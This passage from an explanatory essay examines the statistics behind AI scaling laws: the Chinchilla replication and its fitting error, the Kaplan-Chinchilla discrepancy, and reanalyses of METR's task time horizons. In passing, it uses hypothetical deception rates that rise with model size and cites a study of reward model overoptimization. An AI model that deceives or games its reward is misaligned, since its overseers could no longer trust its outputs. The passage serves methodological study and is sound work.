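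Clauset and colleagues proposed a test with two parts. The first part measures the largest gap between the data and the best-fitting power law, then generates many artificial data sets from that power law, refits each one and counts how many have a larger gap. If 10% or fewer do, the test rules out the power law. The second part compares the likelihood of the data under the power law with the likelihood under rival forms. Of 24 real data sets that people had thought followed power laws, 17 passed the first part. After the second, the evidence for a power law was convincing for only one, the frequencies of words in *Moby Dick*, because rivals fitted the others about as well or better.

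These were distributions, such as how many cities have each population, not plots of one quantity against another. The estimators don't apply directly to scaling plots, but a power law fitted to a scaling plot still needs to be tested against other functional forms.

The strength of the evidence for a power law depends on which alternative it is compared with. Clauset and colleagues could rule out the exponential in all but three data sets, but they could rule out the log-normal in only one. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) reports that a power law beat an exponential in all five of its settings. It compared them by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is twice the number of fitted constants minus twice the log-likelihood (lower is better). *On the origin of neural scaling laws* also found that power laws fitted much better than exponentials in nearly every case. Both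 results count against an exponential, but an exponential is easy to beat because it bends so sharply on log-log axes.

*Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) set five criteria for an adequate fit before the researchers looked at the results. These included accurately predicting the loss at a data size left out of the fit and comparing the power law with two other curves. The researchers then fitted power laws to the loss at eight training-set sizes, from 25,000 to 3.2 million words. None of the main fits met all five criteria. One power law accounted for 96.5% of the variation (R² = 0.965), but its small-sample AIC, where lower is better, was 71.9, compared with 58.5 for a straight line against the logarithm of data size. The researchers note that power laws may still hold in other set-ups.

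R² can also hide large differences between good fits. In one comparison in *Skaling* (2026), the Chinchilla equation had an R² of 0.995 and a rival equation 0.998, but the rival's error on points within the tested range was about half as large.

### Exponentials that average to a power law

Even a real power law need not reveal how the underlying process works. Suppose a model attempts each problem in a set k times, with independent attempts, and its chance of success per attempt is p. The chance that every attempt fails is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially as k grows. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the problems, the average chance of k failures is

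∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1)

For large k this is a power law with an exponent of −1.

| Attempts | All fail, p = 50% | All fail, p = 1% | Average over all problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 99% | 50% |
| 9 | 0.2% | 91% | 10% |
| 99 | almost 0 | 37% | 1% |
| 999 | almost 0 | 0.004% | 0.1% |

As the number of attempts per problem, k, grows, the easy problems soon stop contributing to the average failure rate, which then depends on ever harder ones. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern when Pythia models, a family of open language models, attempted 128 mathematics problems. They measured the negative logarithm of the success rate, meaning the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. This quantity is close to the failure rate once failures are rare. It fell exponentially with k on each problem, but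 it fell as a power law when they averaged the success rate across problems before taking the logarithm. They proved that this second curve falls as k^(−b) if the share of problems with a single-attempt success chance near p is proportional to p^(b−1) for small p. Under mild conditions, it follows that power law only if the problems are distributed this way.

So the exponent describes the mix of problems, and a small change to the mix can make the power law fail. Removing the hardest 1% of problems from the even spread changes the average to 0.99^k/(k + 1). After nine attempts, the average is 9.1% instead of 10%, a difference that few plots would show. After 999 attempts, it is about 23,000 times smaller than the power law predicts.

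### The Chinchilla replication

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked how developers should divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more training text. The team, at DeepMind, trained over 400 models and answered the question in three ways. The third was to fit one equation to the final loss of all the runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

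Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The second term is the loss due to limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited data. Training takes about C = 6ND operations. Substituting D = C/(6N) and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives

N^(α+β) = (αA/βB)·(C/6)^β

so the best model size grows as C^a, with a = β/(α + β). If a is 0.5, a hundredfold increase in compute should go into a model ten times as large and ten times as much text.

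The first two methods gave an exponent near 0.5 and a ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. The team used that ratio for Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and outperformed larger models. But the third method gave an exponent of 0.454, with a reported interval of 0.454 to 0.455, and implied about 70 tokens per parameter.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to repeat the third fit. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered it from a published vector graphic, whose file stores the position and colour of every point. They used the axis labels to convert positions to model size and compute, and the colour scale to convert colours to loss, to within about 0.01. This gave 245 runs. They left five out of the main fit because those runs had unusually high losses and very few tokens per parameter.

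| Constant | Original fit | Refit, 240 runs (standard error) | Refit with the five outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 (0.03) | 1.89 (0.04) |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 (124.6) | 463.3 (145.0) |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085 (1,293) | 12,530 (61,650) |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 (0.02) | 0.345 (0.02) |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 (0.02) | 0.452 (0.05) |

B is five times as large in the refit, but the two sets of constants give similar predictions within the data. For 100 billion tokens, the floor plus the data term comes to 1.693 + 0.302 = 1.995 with the old constants and 1.817 + 0.197 = 2.014 with the new ones. The refit gives a as 0.513, with a standard error of 0.018. The paper's appendix lists almost the same value with the outliers included, but the α and β in the last column imply 0.57, so the exponent may depend on those five runs more than the paper suggests.

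The clearest sign of a problem was how narrow the published interval was. A standard error of 0.018 gives an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, roughly 50 times as wide as the published one. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, an interval that narrow would need about 50² times as many runs, or about 600,000 instead of 240.

One of the original paper's lead authors explained that the team had averaged the Huber loss over the runs instead of summing it. Averaging doesn't move the minimum, but it makes every improvement smaller, and the optimizer stops when improvements fall below a threshold. If the threshold were 0.001, a step that reduces the summed loss by 0.1 would keep the optimizer going, but with 400 runs the same step reduces the average by only 0.00025. The optimizer therefore stopped too early in the main fit. It also stopped too early on every redrawn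 data set in the bootstrap, so the constants hardly moved from their starting values and the interval came out far too narrow.

The paper also rounded too coarsely, printing β as 0.28 when the value in its source file comments was 0.2849. At 100 billion tokens, the rounding makes the data term 13% too large, which adds about 0.04 to the predicted loss. Besiroglu and colleagues compared the fits by log-likelihood, where higher is better. The printed constants scored 562, the unrounded ones 838 and the refit 880. Rounding accounts for most of the visible misfit, but the remaining gap is far larger than chance would produce.

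The main recommendation held up. The corrected third method agrees with the first two, at about 20 tokens per parameter. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) took 115 points from a different figure in the paper and also got an exponent of about 0.50. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) deliberately distorted the models' parameter counts in four ways. They found that the key results withstood sizable changes, though systematic errors could make the best ratio of tokens to parameters change with scale. The precision did not hold up, however. Besiroglu and colleagues found that, for training runs of 10²⁶ operations or more, anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter was consistent with their fit.

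In the terms used earlier, this was a plain error rather than an overstated finding, because the original authors accepted the correction. Outsiders could find it only because the figure's format happened to preserve the data.

### Why Kaplan and Chinchilla disagreed

Two years before Chinchilla, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had also fitted a power law for the best model size. Their exponent was 0.88 before an adjustment and 0.73 after it. At 0.73, with a hundred times as much compute, the best model is 29 times as large but trains on only 3.5 times as much text. Developers followed this result when they built GPT-3 and several later models. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the earlier team had not matched the learning rate schedule to the length of each run. The learning rate controls how much a model changes at each training step, and developers usually lower it towards the end.

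Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this with over 900 training runs. They first reproduced a result close to Kaplan's 0.88, then changed the set-up one step at a time. These are their results on one of two text collections:

| Set-up | Exponent a | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.835 | 0.999 |
| Also counts the last layer's compute | 0.706 | 0.998 |
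| Also shortens the warm-up | 0.602 | 0.993 |
| Also matches learning rate decay to each run | 0.571 | 0.998 |
| Tunes the optimizer for each model size, without decay | 0.497 | 0.997 |

The warm-up is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises. Kaplan's warm-up was so long that small models needed extra text to finish it, which made them look as if they needed more data than they did. Matching the learning-rate decay to each run made little difference, although Hoffmann and colleagues had favoured mismatched decay as the explanation.

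Every row has an R² of at least 0.993, so any one of these plots, seen alone, would look like an excellent straight-line fit. The 95% intervals are also narrow (0.82 to 0.85 in the first row and 0.49 to 0.50 in the last) because they reflect only the noise within one set-up.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, gave a simpler explanation. Kaplan's team had left out embedding parameters, which convert words into numbers and back, and which make up most of a tiny model but a negligible share of a large one. Pearce and Song modelled the total parameter count as N + ωN^(1/3), where N is the count without embeddings and ω is about 47,500, so embeddings make up half of a model when N is about 10 million. They put this formula into the Chinchilla equation and simulated models across Kaplan's range, from under 1,000 parameters to 1.6 billion. The best model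 size was no longer a power law in compute. Its slope on log-log axes starts at β/(α/3 + β), or 0.76 with the corrected constants, rises slightly and then falls towards 0.51. A single straight line fitted across the range had a slope of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which constants they used.

The two papers agree that counting matters but not on how much. In Porian's experiments, it accounts for about 0.13 of the 0.34 difference, while Pearce and Song attribute much of the difference to counting and small scale. This may be partly because Porian's smallest model had 5 million parameters, while Pearce and Song's simulation went down to 790 parameters, where embeddings matter far more. The order in which Porian's team made its changes could also affect how much each seems to contribute. Both papers still support the Chinchilla exponent.

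### Bias in the parabola method

The second Chinchilla method is more popular than the third because it avoids a difficult search. For each of several compute budgets, researchers train models of different sizes, fit a parabola to loss as a function of log N, and take its lowest point as the best size. They then fit a power law to those lowest points.

Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, showed that fitting a parabola can give wrong answers even with noise-free data. If α and β differ, the true curve is steeper on one side of its minimum than on the other. A parabola is symmetrical, so its lowest point falls slightly to one side of the true minimum. This shift is the same at every budget, so the exponent is correct but every recommended size is off by the same factor. With Chinchilla's own constants, the predicted number of tokens was 0.3% too low when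 the tested sizes ranged from half to twice the best size, and 5.1% too low when they ranged from a sixteenth to 16 times the best size. When α was three times β, the prediction from the wider range was 23% too low.

Another bias arises when researchers misjudge the best model size and test mostly models that are too large, or mostly ones that are too small. If their guess is off by the same factor at every budget, the exponent again comes out right. If that factor changes with the budget, the exponent is wrong too, and the error grows the further the fit is extrapolated.

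Czech and colleagues extracted data from a figure in Meta's Llama 3 paper and applied both methods. At the compute used for the largest Llama 3 model, the parabola method recommended about 60% more tokens than the direct fit. Following that recommendation would waste 6.5% of the compute, or about $1.4 million (90% interval $0.4 million to $2.9 million). The waste estimate assumes the direct fit is correct, but the two methods nearly agreed after the team removed off-centre and nearly flat curves, which supports their diagnosis.

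They also made the direct fit easier. For any given α and β, the equation is linear in E, A and B, so ordinary least squares finds those three exactly. The optimizer then has to search over only α and β. On noise-free data, this method recovered all five constants almost perfectly.

However, better optimization doesn't make the answer unique. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) uses a method that proves how close a fit is to the best possible one. On four published data sets, a standard search from 3,125 starting points ended with a fitting loss between 2% and 180% above the minimum. The paper also finds other constants that fit at least as well as those the search returned. When these fits are extended to 300 times the largest compute in the data, their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differ by a factor of 14 to 146. Some of that spread comes from poor searching,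 but in an artificial data set, two fits that were both within 1% of the minimum still differed by a factor of 75. These ranges show how little the data may constrain a prediction that a paper reports as a single curve, though they aren't confidence intervals, because a 1% tolerance doesn't correspond to a fixed probability.

### What scaling papers disclose

Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, checked whether readers could repeat such fits. Of 51 papers on scaling, 45 gave an equation, but only 28 described how they fitted it. Analysis code was available for 19, and scores or model checkpoints for 17. Most papers that stated the number of points fitted used fewer than 50. They also propose a reporting checklist.

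Li and colleagues then refitted the Chinchilla equation to three data sets, changing one choice at a time. They used the points that Besiroglu's team had recovered, the runs from Porian's team, and their own new models, which had 12 million to 1 billion parameters.

The choice of which runs to include in the fit could largely determine the recommended number of tokens per parameter. With only models trained on at most 18 tokens per parameter, the recommended ratio was below 18 at large budgets, and with only models trained on at least 22, it was above 22. Removing the larger models also shifted the recommendation considerably, as did using one learning rate for every size.

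The choice of starting point affected the results in a way consistent with the Chinchilla error. On the recovered data, a search that started at the published constants ended almost exactly there, although the full grid of 4,500 starting points found a better fit. Someone who checked the published law by starting from its own constants would have wrongly confirmed it. Changing the loss function generally had less effect, though the recommended model sizes still covered a wide range. Including checkpoints from the middle of training only sometimes made the fits more stable.

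Li and colleagues often describe a refit by how close it comes to the published Chinchilla law, which measures agreement with that law rather than accuracy. On their own models, the full grid search often gave the law furthest from Chinchilla's. Their comparisons are good evidence that fitting choices matter, but they don't establish which choices are right.

### The same tools with fewer points

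The survey covers one paper central to alignment, Gao and colleagues' study of reward model overoptimization. It lists no fitting method, loss function or starting points for that paper, but it reports that the team validated its equations.

Pretraining suits curve fitting because its loss is a continuous measure averaged over millions of tokens, and the Chinchilla team had hundreds of runs. Alignment researchers use the same equations and software on rates measured from a few hundred prompts, often for fewer than six models. If they fit an equation with three constants to four models, they have only one spare data point for checking whether the curve has the wrong shape.

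With only a few data points, it is easier to show whether a quantity rises or falls than to show the shape of the curve. The invented deception rates clearly rise with model size, but when both curves are fitted by maximum likelihood, the four results are only about 3% more probable under the power law than under a straight line against the logarithm of size. If the fitted power law were true, the team would need about 3,000 prompts per model, instead of 200, for it to have a higher likelihood than the straight line 95% of the time.

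## Fitting a success curve to estimate a time horizon

METR's time horizons rest on far more data than most alignment plots. Each AI model makes about 1,800 attempts at software tasks, and METR fits a curve with only two constants to the results. But the plot shows just one number from each curve, the task length at which predicted success is 50%, and that number can change a lot when an analyst fits the curve differently. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* links to the analysis code and raw data, so outsiders have been able to try other fits.

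### From timed tasks to a horizon

The suite METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, which take people from one second to more than 20 hours. To set a task's length, METR times software engineers as they attempt it and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of 1 hour and 4 hours give a length of 2 hours. For the 29% of tasks without usable times, METR uses an expert's estimate.

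Each model then attempts each task, usually eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. Barry (2026), in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a research note for METR, sets out what happens next. The chance of success on a task of length t is P = σ(β(log h − log t)), the S-curve given earlier, with horizon h and steepness β. METR looks for the h and β that maximise

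Σ w·[S·log P + (1 − S)·log(1 − P)]

where S is the share of attempts that succeeded and w is the task's weight. The tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks, and each task's weight is 1 divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

For the confidence interval, METR resamples task families with replacement, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, and refits the curve each time. Resampling only the attempts would make the interval far too narrow. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that a model's attempts at a task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% that a fitted curve would predict if attempts were independent. Eight attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than one attempt at each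 of eight tasks.

Even with this much data, the intervals are wide. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the suite has few very long tasks and that the newest models could solve nearly all of the tasks in it.

### The 80% horizon

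The same curve gives the task length for any other success rate p:

horizon at p = h·(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For p = 0.8, the term in brackets is 1/4. If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, which is close to METR's fit for Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6), or about 1 hour 11 minutes. If β were 1, the 50% horizon would still be 12 hours, but the 80% horizon would be 3 hours.

Two constants determine the whole curve, so METR can't fit its top and bottom separately. As Kwa (2026) points out in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, another METR note, a model's 80% horizon can therefore fall when the model gets better at tasks it used to solve 20% of the time. The extra successes on long tasks make the best-fitting curve shallower, and a shallower curve predicts more failures on short tasks, even if the model does as well on them as before. Kwa would prefer a flexible curve constrained only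 to fall as tasks get longer. METR hadn't switched, partly because the 80% figure began as an afterthought and partly because it wanted a method that people could easily understand.

### A penalty that flattened the curves

Until 3 March 2026, METR's code fitted the curve by maximising 10 times the log-likelihood minus β², where β is the curve's slope. The β² term penalised steep curves. Barry calls the penalty a mistake. Removing it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The news site Aigazine had reported METR's earlier estimate for Opus 4.6 as about 14.5 hours, with an interval of 6 to almost 98 hours.

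The penalty made every curve slightly too shallow, which raised the horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones. A flattening curve pivots around the task lengths that constrain it most. For a strong model, most tasks are shorter than the horizon, so the pivot is to the left of the 50% point and flattening moves that point to the right. For a weak model, most tasks are longer, so the 50% point moves to the left. The mistake therefore slightly exaggerated both the latest horizons and their growth.

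This was a plain error, and METR corrected it. The correction was also small beside the interval around either estimate.

### Fewer failures, shorter horizon

Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that should have been very easy for it. To see how much this mattered, Barry altered the data to count every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. Although this only turned failures into successes, the estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

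This happens because maximum likelihood heavily penalises failures on tasks where the curve predicts success. A failure on a task with a predicted success rate of P adds −log(1 − P) to the total misfit, which is 3.9 if the curve predicted 98% and 6.9 if it predicted 99.9%. A few failures on very short tasks therefore favour a curve whose predictions there stay further below 100%, and since each curve has only one slope, it has to be shallow everywhere. Without those failures, a steeper curve fits better. Slopes of about 0.6 with the failures and 0.95 without them reproduce Barry's figures.

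| Task length | Real data (h = 12 hours, β = 0.6) | Altered data (h = 9 hours, β = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98.1% | 99.7% |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 97% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 89% |
| 5.5 hours | 61% | 61% |
| 9 hours | 54% | 50% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 43% |
| 24 hours | 40% | 28% |

The curves cross at 5.5 hours. The steeper one is higher for shorter tasks and lower for longer ones, so it falls to 50% at a shorter task length. Results on much longer tasks could have constrained the right-hand side of the fit, but the suite had no task over 30 hours. Among the models Barry tested, only Opus 4.6 had a much shorter estimated horizon as a result, probably because its horizon was closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks.

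Barry then fitted eleven alternatives to METR's curve. Some gave all models the same slope, or capped the chance of success at 99.5% to allow for occasional slips. Others used curves that approach 100% more slowly, or minimised squared error, which penalises a failure almost equally whether the predicted chance of success was 98% or 99.9%. A few assumed no equation and averaged the results of tasks of similar length. For Opus 4.6, estimates from the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. Most of these methods gave recent models 50% horizons up to 35% shorter than METR's method did, and 80% horizons up to 100% longer.

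Barry also checked which curve best predicted a model's results on task families left out of the fit. The curve with one slope for all models did best on both measures, which suggests that estimating a slope for each model adds more noise than information. For Opus 4.6, that curve puts the 50% horizon at a little over 8 hours. Both this choice and METR's are defensible, but the evidence slightly favours the shared slope.

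### Public tasks and uncertain human times

About 15% of the tasks are public, so developers could have trained on them, although METR asks them not to. Leaving out the public tasks raised or lowered most models' 50% horizons by 5% to 10%, but it lowered Opus 4.6's by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from removing RE-Bench, a set of five long machine-learning problems. From the previous model, Opus 4.5, to Opus 4.6, the success rates on four of these problems rose from 0% to 100%, 25% to 100%, 25% to 86%, and 50% to 100%.

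Barry suspects that the drop just shows how far a handful of tasks can move a horizon. Cheating is not the most likely explanation, because Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised them, and the model is good at similar optimisation problems elsewhere.

The human times are uncertain too. Barry estimates that 80% of individual engineers' times are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of experts' estimates are within a factor of 4. These errors don't simply cancel, because the tasks with the longest recorded times will include some whose times are too high. A "16-hour" task that a model solves may really be a 6-hour one. Early in 2026, Barry estimated that people had timed only about five of the 30 longest tasks.

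One way to correct for noise in the task lengths is to add more, see how the horizon changes, and extrapolate back to no noise. Barry estimates that doubling the noise variance raises Opus 4.6's horizon by 56%, so removing the noise should divide it by 1.56, a cut of 36%. The simulations ranged from no change to a 150% increase, so the cut could be anywhere from nothing to 60%. A cruder check, capping every task at 8 hours, lowered recent models' horizons by 10% to 15%.

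| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| With the penalty, as first published | 14.5 hours |
| Penalty removed | 12.0 hours |
| Failures under 15 minutes changed to successes | 9 hours |
| One slope for all models | about 8 hours |
| Corrected for noisy human times | 7.6 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours |
| Private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5.3 hours |

All these figures are within METR's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, though the last is barely inside it. Barry thinks the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than the analysis does, and the interval already allows for it. But the interval extends much further above 12 hours than below it, while nearly all of Barry's variations lower the estimate.

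At least one correction would lengthen the horizons. METR ignores people who tried a task and failed. If one engineer finishes in 2 hours and another gives up after 8, METR records a length of 2 hours, although the second engineer would clearly have needed longer. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounts for failed attempts and finds that horizons rise by 28% to 47%. If this correction and Barry's 36% cut for noise were multiplied together, the horizon of Opus 4.6 would fall by only 6% to 18%. ErnestScribbler also found that including the uncertainty in human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

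### Fourteen tasks for a year of progress

The pseudonymous writer shash42 made an earlier critique in *How to game the METR plot* (2025). During 2025 the leading models' horizons rose from about 1 hour to about 4, and the suite METR was then using had only 14 tasks in that range. That is about seven tasks per doubling, so solving one more task lengthens a model's horizon by very roughly 10%. The task descriptions were public, and many of the tasks were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning problems, which developers were already training their models to do. A company could therefore lengthen its model's horizon without intending to or making the model better at long tasks in general.

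The post also gives an example of a poor fit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in about 60% of attempts at tasks of 1 to 2 hours, but METR estimated its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. The model failed every attempt at tasks of 2 to 4 hours, and those failures pulled the curve below the observed rates for shorter tasks. That group had only six tasks, most of them cybersecurity contests.

shash42's boldest objection was that the exponential trend follows almost automatically from the logistic curve. Using only each model's overall accuracy and a fixed slope, shash42 recovered nearly the same trend in horizons, without knowing which tasks the models had solved. Some simple arithmetic shows why this works. There are about 17 doublings between 1 second and 30 hours. If the tasks were spread evenly over them, each extra 6 percentage points of accuracy would double the horizon. One commenter noted that Opus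 4.5 had solved 75% of the tasks and GPT-5 70%, and that the first had about twice the second's horizon.

The replies showed that the exponential trend does not depend on the logistic curve. A METR employee replaced the curve with a straight line against the logarithm of task length, and horizons still grew exponentially. Another commenter used local regression and got wider intervals but a similar trend. The METR employee attributed the trend to the spread of task lengths over a logarithmic scale and a roughly steady rise in accuracy. That rise reflects the models themselves, since the trend would have been flat in a year when accuracy did not improve. The objection about the small number of tasks and their familiar topics still stands.

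### Are the 80% horizons ten times too long?

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) compared shapes for the long-run trend and also claimed that METR's 80% horizons were roughly ten times too long. Moss used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each student together. It allows tasks that take people equally long to differ in how hard they are for AI.

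When tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, an 80% horizon can mean either the length at which a model has an 80% chance of solving a task of typical difficulty, or the length at which it solves 80% of all tasks of that length. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving a typical one-hour task, and that a third of one-hour tasks are typical, a third are easier by 2.5 units of log-odds, and a third are harder by the same amount. The model's chances are then 80%, 98% and 25%, which average only 68%, because the hard tasks lower the average more than the easy ones raise it. If its chance on a typical task is 50% instead, the two meanings agree, because the chances are 50%, 92% and 8%, which average 50%.

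Moss argued that METR calculated the horizon for typical tasks of a given length, whereas users care about all tasks of that length. METR reported an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Moss estimated 21 minutes for typical tasks and 0.8 minutes for all tasks.

Kwa and Barry replied that METR's method is closer to the average over all tasks. METR fits the curve to the results of every attempt, including attempts at unusually hard or easy tasks, without estimating what a typical task is. The spread in difficulty makes the curve shallower. Barry had built a similar statistical model and also averaged over all tasks, but got 80% horizons for recent AI models about twice as long as METR's. Barry guessed that the disagreement arose because Moss had counted errors in the experts' time estimates as real differences in difficulty, which makes tasks seem more varied than they are.

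Moss conceded that it was wrong to describe METR's method as a calculation for typical tasks, but did not accept that the method gives the proper average either. Moss also thought that any estimate of the 80% horizon from the public data would depend heavily on prior assumptions.

METR has the stronger argument here. Local regression averages the success rate among tasks of similar recorded length, which is close to what Moss wanted. In Barry's tests, it gave Opus 4.6 an 80% horizon of about 67 minutes, compared with about 70 from METR's curve. If METR's curve had overstated the horizon by a factor of ten, the two estimates would have been much further apart. The 80% horizon is still less certain than the 50% one, and most of Barry's alternatives made it longer.

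### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's curve also assumes that each doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption. They used METR's results for 26 AI systems and replaced log t with a flexible function f(log t) that never decreases and is the same for every system.

The fitted function is close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks that take people 25 minutes were only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take 3 minutes. A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore reflected a much smaller increase in task difficulty than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold.

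Nguyen and Fithian tested two versions of their method by dividing the 79 task families into five groups and predicting the results in each group from a fit to the other four. One of their scores tests the horizon directly. At the 80% level, the penalty is 0.8 for each failure on a task shorter than the horizon and 0.2 for each success on a longer one, so one failure below the horizon counts as much as four successes above it. They combined four scores with three ways of weighting the tasks, which gave 12 measures. Both versions beat the common-slope curve on all 12, and that curve had beaten METR's original method on 11.

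The improvement came mostly from GPT-4-era systems, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of their new horizons fall outside METR's 95% intervals, which can happen because those intervals don't account for uncertainty about the curve's shape. For most individual systems, the difference in predictive score was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. For the strongest systems, all three curves nearly coincide, so the flat stretch doesn't cast doubt on recent horizons measured in hours. It could matter again if METR adds longer tasks, since difficulty may not keep rising steadily with length.

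Barry had also tried flexible curves, fitting a separate one to each model, but they predicted no better than the simpler curve. Nguyen and Fithian shared one function across all the models, so they could use every model's results to estimate it.

They noticed that METR's published horizons, after rescaling, match their estimates of each system's overall ability almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and better than they match the new horizons. METR's plot may therefore show the systems' relative ability more accurately than it shows how many minutes of human work each can do.

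### Why the growth rate is sturdier

Most of these disputes concern the level of the horizons and leave the growth rate almost unchanged. If every human time is too low by a factor k, every horizon is too low by the same factor. Correcting the error moves the whole line up by log k on a logarithmic axis and keeps its slope. ErnestScribbler varied the treatment of human times in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, even when individual horizons changed by a factor of 2.3. Moss used a quite different method and got a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1), close to METR's estimate at the time. Nguyen and Fithian did not challenge the exponential growth either.

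An error in the time horizons changes the slope of the trend line only if it varies along the line. Such an error would arise if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger engineers, a possibility that ErnestScribbler describes and the public data can't rule out. Suppose horizons rose from 1 hour to 16 in 16 months, doubling every 4 months. If the engineers who timed the longest tasks were twice as fast as those who timed the one-hour tasks, the last horizon would be 32 hours at the slower engineers' speed. Horizons would then have doubled five times instead of four, and the doubling time would fall to 3.2 months.

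Growth between two successive models is much less certain than growth over several years. METR estimated that the time horizon of Opus 4.6 was 1.3 doublings above that of Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released two and a half months earlier. If we count only private tasks and assume that the horizon of Opus 4.5 stays roughly the same, as most models' horizons did, the gap shrinks to about 0.6 doublings. An analyst who inferred a sudden acceleration from the published estimates would have been relying largely on four RE-Bench problems.

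The growth rate also depends on how the horizon is defined. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, another outside reanalysis, defines it as the longest task length at which a model is more reliable than the people METR timed. By that definition, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. The new horizon is where the human and AI success curves cross. When the two curves have similar slopes, a small rise in one moves the crossing a long way. If the slopes stay fixed and the human curve is a fraction r as steep as the AI curve, the crossing moves 1/(1 − r) times as far as the 50% point, measured in doublings. An r of 0.72 would be enough to shorten the doubling time from 6.8 months to 1.9. This result doesn't refute METR's rate, because it measures a different quantity, but it shows that METR's rate is robust only for horizons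 defined by a fixed success threshold.

All of these checks also reuse METR's tasks, so although they are good evidence that the growth rate does not come from the curve-fitting, they are much weaker evidence that the same rate would hold for other kinds of work. Changing the task suite is a somewhat harder test. When METR (2026) moved to the larger suite in January, its new horizon estimates for 14 models were generally within the old confidence intervals, though the two suites share many tasks.

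### The November 2026 update

METR responds to the shortage of long tasks in its latest results. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report METR's evaluations of public models on skills that could speed up AI research, and conclude that these skills are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. The update includes robustness checks, and its appendices cover how METR estimated task difficulty and diagnosed the fitted horizons.

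According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. METR also added more open-ended tasks, and models did worse where the work called for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A long time horizon on tasks with checkable answers therefore doesn't show that a model is good at choosing what to work on.

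A doubling time that spans the old and new task suites is reliable only if it uses results from some models that attempted both, with the same curve fitted to those results. If the new tasks are harder for AI than old tasks of the same length, even an unchanged model will have a shorter horizon on them, so growth across the switch will look too slow. Growth will look too fast if the new tasks are easier.

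## Extending a trend beyond the data

METR's time horizons have grown at a similar rate under most ways of fitting them. Their future growth is still uncertain, because a forecast also depends on the functional form of the trend, and several forms often fit past data about equally well.

### Why good fits disagree about the future

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss fitted four shapes to the growth of AI ability over time. In the linear version, ability rises steadily and the horizon grows exponentially. Ability growth accelerates in the quadratic version, can accelerate or slow down in the power law, and follows an S-curve with a ceiling in the saturating version. Moss scored each shape by how well it predicted each result when fitted to the rest of the results, and the scores were nearly equal.

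| Shape | Mean date for a one-month horizon | Mean date for a 125-year horizon | 95% interval for 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
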